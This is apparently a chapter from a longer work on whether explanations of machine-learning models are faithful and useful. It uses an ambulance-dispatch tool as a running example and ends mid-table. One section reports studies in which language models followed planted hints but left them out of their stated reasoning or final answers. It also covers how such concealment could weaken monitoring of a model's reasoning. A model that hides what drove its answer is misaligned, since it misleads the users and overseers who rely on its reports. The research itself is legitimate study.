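If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a trained image classifier and its heat map for a photograph of a bird, replaced the weights (the learned numbers) in the layer nearest the output with random ones, and drew the map again. They then did the same to the next layer down, and so on until no learned weights were left. In a second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, this network could only guess on new images, and its maps should have differed from those of a properly trained one.

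Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which traces the score back only to the network's last image-processing layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it moves back through the network, gave nearly the same map no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. Such maps probably convince people because a crisp outline of a bird looks like evidence that the network has detected the bird.

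With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, yet the bird remained visible. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the image can be seen in the map whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a legitimate one. If a hospital's radiologists say the heat maps look right, that is therefore very weak evidence that the maps match the model.

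Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the maps highlight the regions the model really uses. The low similarity shows that the maps depend on the model's weights. But a map that turned into noise at the slightest change in the weights would also pass, so the test can rule out a method without being able to confirm that one is accurate.

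### Planting a cue and deleting inputs

A developer can test an explanation by altering the training data so that the right explanation is known in advance. For example, if every recording of a cardiac arrest has a faint beep and no other recording does, the dispatch tool will very likely learn to rely on the beep. An explanation that lists only words about breathing would then be wrong.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested saliency maps on pictures that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, so a correct map had to highlight the object that determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, although it had failed randomisation tests in 2018. The paper concludes that the results of randomisation tests depend on the images. If a picture shows only a bird, a map has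 little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

The deletion test works on the model as it is, without a specially designed task. If an explanation ranks "not breathing" first, deleting those words should change the risk estimate more than deleting a low-ranked word. The test would have revealed the mismatch in the dispatch model, where the breathing report has a positive Shapley value but deleting it raises the risk estimate.

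A long transcript with many words deleted is unlike anything in the training data, so the estimate may fall because the text is strange, not because the missing words mattered. Remove and Retrain addresses this by also deleting the top-ranked inputs from the training data and retraining the model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use post-hoc explanations on models they have no access to. A call centre that has bought its software, for example, cannot retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model, which may rely on "gurgling" where the old one relied on "not breathing" and be almost as accurate.

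### When methods disagree

Researchers can compare explanation methods with one another without rigging a task or retraining a model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. Most minded if the methods put different inputs at the top, ordered them differently, or differed on whether an input counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most didn't mind if the scores differed, since the methods use different scales.

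The researchers turned these complaints into measures and applied them to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts about a defendant, the two methods in 10 of the 15 pairs ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed somewhat more on which facts belonged in the top five, but any two lists of five drawn from seven facts must share at least three facts. For a network that sorted news by topic, the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10 per cent of the time.

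The strongest and weakest agreement between explanation methods both occurred on images. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Both of these methods scored single pixels.

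Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right about the model. For example, a tool might add two points for each symptom and one for each decade of age over 50. For an 80-year-old patient with one symptom, the gradient ranks symptoms first, because another symptom would add more than another decade. Multiplying the gradient by the input ranks age first, because age supplied three of the patient's five points. Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between these two methods on every model they trained on the reoffending data.

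Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that their explanations match the model. LIME and SHAP, for example, work in similar ways, so they can easily share a mistake. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more, with the developer choosing how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users some confusion, but it would also remove any warning the disagreement gave. A developer can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

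Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations for the reoffending network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. Since specialists with unlimited time usually had no sound way to choose, the supplier should choose a method and test it before a dispatcher uses the tool, rather than leave the choice to her.

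### Language models that explain themselves

A supplier might also build the dispatch tool on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Many of these models generate written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike MYCIN's printed rules, this text may leave out factors that influenced the answer.

Suppose the call record includes a note that the last call from this address was a hoax. The model lowers its risk estimate because of the note, but its reasoning mentions only that the patient is groaning. A dispatcher who reads the reasoning cannot know that the note lowered the estimate.

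Researchers use hints to test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint (for example, that a Stanford professor favours answer B), and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. Then they check whether the hint's influence appears in the stated reasoning. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that models systematically followed hints without mentioning them.

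Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, described the cue's influence more often than non-reasoning models. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 did so 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a non-reasoning model from the same company. Chen and colleagues (2025) measured lower rates for reasoning models, with 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

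Young ran a larger test on 12 reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models admitted this in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The worst model managed 39.7 per cent and the best 89.9 per cent, and a model's size had little to do with it. DeepSeek-R1 was among the 12, so there are now four figures for the same model:

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Admitted the hint |
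|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, judged by one language model | 74.8% |
| Young, phrase search first, then three judges | 94.8% |

Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between. Neither difference can explain the gap between the last two rows, which come from the same texts. The phrase search counted any mention of, say, the professor's opinion as an admission, while the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, across all 12 models, the phrase search gave 97.3 per cent and the judge 53.9 per cent. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of "95 per cent faithful reasoning" without knowing the wording of the hints and the rule for judging.

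*CRoS* (2026) tightens the design by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and only hints that point to a wrong answer, so that the model's own errors are not counted as the hint's influence. It also drops multiple choice, because a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes pick the hinted option.

How often models admitted to using a hint depended as much on the kind of hint as on the model. By the single judge's count, models admitted 79.4 per cent of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. This is a problem for a dispatch room, where misleading information is much more likely to be an earlier assessment than a stolen file.

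A dispatcher who sees only a model's final answer may not learn about the hint. A rough keyword count found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For one of OpenAI's models, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the admission, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Showing the dispatcher the full reasoning is no solution because it is too long, with a median length of 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or parts of words), depending on the model.

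### Beyond planted hints

Success with hints may not carry over to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in the hint setting but by only 2 on general benchmark questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were also generally more faithful in this setting, but not entirely.

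According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning is more reliable when the model cannot do the task without it. Similarly, a person multiplying large numbers on paper needs the intermediate results written there. But the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

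*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across datasets and models, although models tended to be less certain of answers that came with less faithful reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. An operator who overrode a tool whenever its reasoning contained a mistake would therefore reject many correct answers.

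### Looking inside the network

If the text is unreliable, the network's internal activity might be a better source. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network's components do and how they combine to produce an output. It has had some success where researchers know what they are looking for. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) trained detectors on models' internal activity at the moment of answering. The detectors identified reliance on a hint fairly consistently, even in models that do not reason in words. A supplier could try training a similar detector for the hoax note and alert the dispatcher when the note is influencing the estimate.

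Finding a cause that nobody has thought of is harder. Karvonen and colleagues collected examples of odd behavior by language models in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to look for the causes. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts because of the familiar names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

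The researchers then gave another AI system the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use one of three tools that translate the model's internal activity into words or lists of active concepts. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually included both the cause and the behaviour. But in the one tool the researchers checked for this, the output explicitly stated that one produced the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had worked.

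The same kinds of tools had done well on models that researchers had trained to hide a quirk. Such a quirk shows up inside the network as a concept that is absent from the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually in the prompt along with everything else. The negative result covers tools that only read the model's activity, and it provides little evidence about methods that alter the activity and observe the effect.

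Asking the model about itself doesn't solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own answers, and the predictions improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted those changes just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

For now, internal analysis can at most alert the dispatcher to an influence that somebody anticipated. A developer or investigator can do more by rerunning the model on edited inputs, as Karvonen and colleagues did for about one or two dollars per investigation.

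### Verifying outputs instead

In a position paper, Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing attempts to explain black boxes to users with certification by qualified experts. The experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, under protocols agreed by the scientific community, and certify the system if it performed well enough. People would then rely on the system because of its record of performance, without anyone having to make claims about its internal workings. Afroogh and colleagues also call for firmer scientific foundations for the field, systems designed for particular groups of users, and research on models' internals that is not presented as an explanation of the world.

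Afroogh and colleagues cite a review by Hoffman of 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021, most of which gave shallow explanations. Users benefited most from being able to interact with a system and adapt it, but few systems allowed that.

One reply is that explanations help developers find faults that a performance record may hide. LIME revealed such a fault in the classifier that sorted posts by their message headers. Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools are useful for debugging, but criticize explanations meant to win users' trust. Not every method is useful for debugging, though, because a map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomized cannot help developers find faults in those weights.

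*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes a study in which 70 healthcare professionals, rather than developers, edited a model's training data and retrained the model using one of three displays. Those who saw both SHAP-style explanations of the model and information about the quality of its data improved its accuracy significantly more than those who saw only one of the two. No group worked without a display, so the study did not measure how participants would have done without one.

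The other reply is that an operator may have no time to verify anything. Experts can test the dispatch tool on thousands of recorded calls with known outcomes, but the outcome of the present call won't be known until the ambulance arrives. If the tool is certified as right nine times in ten, the dispatcher still has to decide whether it is wrong about this call. I think this is a good objection to replacing explanation entirely with verification, but it doesn't justify post-hoc explanation, which would have to identify the calls the tool gets wrong and mostly hasn't been shown to do so.

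Some outputs, however, can be checked quickly by observation, without knowing how the network works. The dispatcher can ask the caller to put a hand on the man's chest and say whether it is moving, which takes a few seconds. A display that shows the warning depends on the breathing report would still help her choose what to ask.

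## Interpretable models compared with black boxes

If the dispatch tool were an inherently interpretable model, the dispatcher could follow the calculation behind a warning without a separate explanation. The usual argument against such models is that they are less accurate, which in a dispatch room could mean missing more cardiac arrests. How much accuracy an interpretable model loses, if any, depends on the kind of model and data.

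### Scorecards and rule lists

The dispatch scorecard gives three points for no normal breathing, two for no response and one for an age over 60. Its developer could convert the total into a risk with the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}-6)}}$$

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |

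The tool gives a warning at five points, the lowest score with a risk above 25 per cent.

Suppose a woman reports that her 78-year-old husband is not responding and not breathing normally. He scores 3 points for his breathing, 2 for not responding and 1 for his age. The total of 6 means a risk of 50 per cent, so the tool gives a warning. If somebody in the background then says that he is breathing normally, the dispatcher can subtract 3 points and see that the risk is under 5 per cent and the warning no longer applies. If the only mistake was his age and he is 58, he still has 5 points and the warning remains. Subtraction works here because the model only adds up points, but it can fail with Shapley values.

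I invented these points, but an algorithm can choose them from data. Wang, Han and colleagues used one called RiskSLIM to estimate whether defendants would reoffend (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, 2020). RiskSLIM searches for whole-number points that keep the prediction error low, and penalises each fact that it gives points to. Its scorecard for Kentucky gives one point for at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, so a defendant with four prior arrests scores two. The score converts to a risk as above, with 2 in place of 6, so two points mean a 50 per cent risk of a new conviction within two years.

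A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first match decides. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

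$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With λ set to 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule only if that rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use, which takes more than 130 inputs.

A decision tree tests similar conditions but branches after each test. Rudin notes that older tree algorithms, which choose one condition at a time, may end up with 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Searching for the best whole tree or list is computationally much harder, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data.

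### Generalised additive models

Some risks do not fit a few points. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives each input a single weight, so it has to treat the step from age 30 to 40 like the step from 80 to 90. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input a curve instead:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here *y* is the outcome (1 if a patient dies, 0 if not), so *E*[*y*] is the risk. The patient's value for input *j* is *xⱼ*, and *fⱼ* is the curve for that input. The function *g* converts the risk *p* into log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and β₀ is the starting score. Developers shift each curve to average zero over the training patients, so a point above zero raises the risk and a point below zero lowers it.

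Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, built such a model to predict death from pneumonia. A doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age curve, reads off the height, does the same for every other input, and adds the heights to a starting score. That score is −2.2, which corresponds to the overall death rate of about one patient in ten. An age of 86 adds 0.35 and a fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient is average, the total is about −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 per cent risk of death.

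The model also included some pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, because their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate curves. Each pair appears as a heat map. Explainable boosting machines, which most recent comparisons include, are models of this type.

### The pneumonia case

Caruana and colleagues revisited a problem from the mid-1990s, when a project involving several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

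One of the other methods learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. An admissions tool based on this rule would have favored sending them home.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might have learned to predict lower risk for them. The project therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change.

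Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their interpretable additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model reached an AUC of 0.858 on test patients, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two black boxes built from many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

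The asthma pattern reappeared as one of the model's 46 curves. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk in the model, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more intensive care explains these patterns too.

A developer can repair a curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an editing tool that assigns asthmatic patients an average risk, which the paper calls conservative because their real risk may be higher. The tool also smooths the age curve, where the predicted risk of death had jumped by 4.89 per cent between ages 86 and 87.

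Certifying the neural network on its accuracy with test patients alone would have missed this dangerous fault. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that had learned the asthma pattern would have predicted their deaths more accurately.

A post-hoc explanation might have revealed that the network associated asthma with lower risk. An attribution for an asthmatic patient could have given asthma a negative score, and a counterfactual could have shown that the network would estimate a higher risk for the same patient without asthma. A developer who suspected a problem with the asthma input could have switched it on and off for every patient and rerun the network.

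But post-hoc explanations could also have hidden the problem. An input that applies to few patients tends to rank low when its importance is averaged over all patients. An attribution method might have split the credit between asthma and correlated inputs such as wheezing, so that none of them stood out. If the network lowered the risk only for asthmatics with certain other findings, a developer who read a sample of explanations might not have seen any of those cases. Anyone who looked through the additive model's 46 curves and 10 heat maps saw the asthma curve, whether or not they suspected a problem. To understand why the curve pointed down, they also needed to know how hospitals treated asthma, which the model could not show.

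### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models and stop trying to explain black boxes. One reason is that an explanation may be unfaithful, because a substitute model can reproduce a black box's outputs from different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only because race correlates with age and criminal history.

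A scorecard also has a practical advantage, because someone who reads it can see what is missing. A dispatcher who hears gasping, for example, would notice that her card has no row for it. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current offence is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this.

Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain typing errors. If clerks get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three entries.

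The most disputed question is whether interpretable models must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, and criticises a diagram in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals that showed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability without data or units. On data with meaningful inputs, Rudin finds little difference between methods. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

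Rudin's explanation for this is the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime, and the statistician Leo Breiman introduced it into the field. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the set as

$$R(F,f^*,\epsilon)=\{f\in F:\;L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

where *F* is the family of models under consideration, *L* is the error, *f\** is the best model and ε is the extra error that the developer will tolerate. If the best model is wrong on 10 per cent of calls and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on 11 per cent or fewer.

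Rudin argues that a large and varied set of about equally accurate models probably contains at least one simple enough to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves this under certain assumptions, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that noise in the data makes the set larger. The argument seems plausible for predicting reoffending, which nobody can do well and where many models perform about equally badly. It is less reassuring for tasks where the best model is nearly perfect.

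Finding the whole set usually takes too much computation. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that if several very different algorithms perform similarly, the set is probably large.

The choice of ε affects patients as well as models. In the Copenhagen trial, a tool with a detection rate one percentage point lower for confirmed arrests would have missed about 11 more people.

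Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require suppliers to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are, which a call centre could already ask them to do.

### Accuracy on tabular data

Rudin's claim is strongest for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per input. Wang and colleagues predicted six kinds of reoffending over two periods in both Broward County and Kentucky. On every task, the best interpretable model's AUC was within 2.6 percentage points of the best black box's in Broward and within 1.5 in Kentucky. The most accurate interpretable models were mostly additive, though. In Kentucky, where the researchers had about 250,000 records, the three-row scorecards did worse than the other interpretable models.

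The result may not hold for every dataset, even within criminal justice. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) found trade-offs between accuracy and interpretability in parole data from Georgia. However, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives across 20 datasets from different fields and found no strict trade-off.

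Black boxes have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables. It makes predictions for a new table by using the labelled rows as examples, without further training. *TabArena* (2025) found that such models led on small datasets. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of classification tasks. The table below gives average accuracies in per cent. It includes CatBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

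| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 87.2 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 83.9 |

The additive model scores at most two points below CatBoost, the kind of black box Rudin had in mind, and in one comparison scores slightly above it. It scores between 1.4 and 5.1 points below TabICLv2. Eisenberg and colleagues trained every model on at most 1,600 rows, so the gaps could differ for a hospital with far more records.

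Interpretable models can also do much worse on individual datasets than the averages suggest. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.36 and a black box scored 0.97, on a scale from 0 to 1. A decision tree scored 0.93 on the same data, so the choice of interpretable model mattered more there than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box. No single method is a safe default. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for classification, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

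Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise in which a foundation model picks out past cases similar to each new one, and their software uses these to adjust a simple weighted sum that makes the prediction. The method came within 0.3 to 1.6 points of TabICLv2. The weights show exactly how the sum produced the score, but not why the foundation model chose those past cases, so an input with a weight of zero may still have influenced the result. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses a weighted average of past outcomes and reports a loss of 0.2 per cent against an earlier version of TabICL. Its weights also depend on a similarity measure that its network learned.

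### Images, speech and text

Developers of interpretable image models try to make the last steps of a neural network readable. A scorecard for pixels would be useless because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

In a prototype network, training selects parts of training images as typical examples of each class. The network measures how similar the parts of a new photograph are to these prototypes and adds up the similarities. Rudin shows a bird that the network classified as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resembled those of known sparrows. Such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes researchers had built them from. A viewer can see which parts the network matched but may still have to guess in what way it found them similar.

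A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak", and then calculates the answer from those estimates alone. If the estimate for the beak is wrong, a person can correct it and the model recalculates. In a dispatch tool, a speech network could estimate "not breathing" and "not responding", and the scorecard could add up the points. The dispatcher would listen to the caller and correct any wrong entry.

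This works only if each concept score measures the concept it is named after. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined the field's standard test, photographs of 200 bird species. Classifiers given only the concepts human annotators recorded for each image identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time. Reported accuracies for concept models commonly exceed 70 per cent, so the models probably get information from somewhere else. When the researchers restricted the network to small patches of the image, the accuracy they could get from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 per cent. Even then, the network often used the bird's head to score concepts about the wings or tail.

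Some of the gap may be due to careless annotation, since only one person labelled each image. But if the beak score actually tracks the species as a whole, a person who corrects it after looking at the beak gives the next step a number with a different meaning from the one it was trained on. In the dispatch tool, "not breathing" might track panic in the caller's voice, so the dispatcher's correction could have the wrong effect. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, but a supplier should.

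Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced meaningful concepts with random strings of letters, and some models still exceeded 85 per cent accuracy on a set of 100 image classes. These models calculate both the concepts and the answer as weighted sums. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts impose no real restriction. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to prevent this.

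In *AnyBottle* (2026), a concept model matched the accuracy of its black-box teacher on most of six image datasets and came within two points on the others. The loss of accuracy on images can therefore be small, but given the result with random strings, high accuracy is poor evidence that the concepts are responsible for it.

Text can sometimes be turned into a table first, as in a second study by Caruana and colleagues, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days from 3,956 inputs, including summaries of doctors' notes. Their additive model and the best black box had almost identical AUCs, 0.783 and 0.784. None of these comparisons measures how much accuracy a readable model would lose on raw speech or on combined data from several sensors. They are evidence for using a scorecard for the dispatch tool's final step, but not for replacing the network that recognises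 the words.

### Objections to readable models

An interpretable model can be trained on bad data. In the pneumonia records, heart rate was recorded as zero for 91 per cent of patients, because staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No recorded values fell between 40 and 120. Caruana and colleagues discovered this because the model's heart-rate curve had an odd shape. A black box trained on the same records would have had the same defect, but it would have been harder to see. Even with an interpretable model, people will find such defects only if they inspect the model and know enough to be suspicious.

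Readers can also invent reasons for patterns that are not real. In the pneumonia model, risk rises slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest retirement as a cause, but warn that such details may come from chance or correlated inputs. A readable model also may not work in a new place. Wang and colleagues found that models trained in Kentucky did poorly in Broward County, and vice versa.

A second objection is that the inputs may come from a black box. If speech recognition transcribes "he's breathing" as "he's not breathing", the scorecard will add three points and accurately show how it calculated a risk that is wrong. The dispatcher can catch this error more easily than one behind an opaque warning, because it appears in words she can compare with what she heard. It is harder for a radiologist to catch an error in a concept score that no one can check by eye.

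Finally, people may trust a readable model too much. A short list of rules looks like professional common sense, whatever data it came from. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research on real policy problems in which Andrew Bell and colleagues found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes. A dispatcher can add three, two and one without asking whether breathing deserves three points. Only experiments with people can show how often she would notice that the total was wrong.

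## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

In most experiments on explanations, participants make a series of decisions for which the researchers know the right answers. One group decides alone, another also sees an AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. To test whether participants notice wrong advice, the researchers include some, either by picking cases on which a real model errs or by writing the advice themselves. They measure the effect of the explanation by comparing the last two groups, because a comparison with the group that decided alone would also include the effect of the advice.

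Some experiments show participants the advice immediately, as the dispatch tool would. Others ask for an unaided decision first, then show the advice and let participants change their minds. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this second design, at least in part. This design makes it clear whom the advice influenced, but it gives participants thinking time that a dispatcher may not have.

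For human control, the most important result is how well people decide when the advice is wrong, because when it is right, someone who accepts it without checking scores as well as someone who checks it. Reported trust is no substitute for this measurement. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people to rate how well a language model had justified its answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with an explanation but no sources scored 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

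### Seeing the whole model

The closest test of something like the dispatch scorecard is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw the sum behind each prediction, including $350,000 for each bathroom. The sum used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

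In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-fact sum were best at guessing what the model would predict, one of the measures of a good explanation that DARPA proposed in 2016. But these participants followed the model's ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-fact black box, although following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

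The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price for it was unreasonably high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. Participants who could see the price per bathroom could see what caused the error, yet they corrected it less than participants who saw a black-box model.

The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to the national average. It disappeared in a third, in which participants estimated every price before they knew about the model. The researchers suspected that the visible numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they told some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. This warning improved their estimates, and those who saw the sum then did about as well as those who did not.

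The warning contained no information about the model. Similarly, a dispatcher might gain more from a note that the caller is speaking through an interpreter than from a list of points, because the note alerts her that the scorecard may not fit the call. However, distraction is only one possible reason for the results. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. Those who could see the sum guessed high, as the model did, and may have kept their own estimates close to that guess.

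### Highlighted words and heat maps

Many early studies found that people made more accurate decisions when they had explanations, and concluded that the explanations helped. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people were. In one study, participants identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy on their own and 74.6 per cent with help, while the AI alone reached 87.0 per cent. Anything that made them agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood it better.

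Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the questions. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an answer.

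| Beer reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with recommendation and confidence | 89% |
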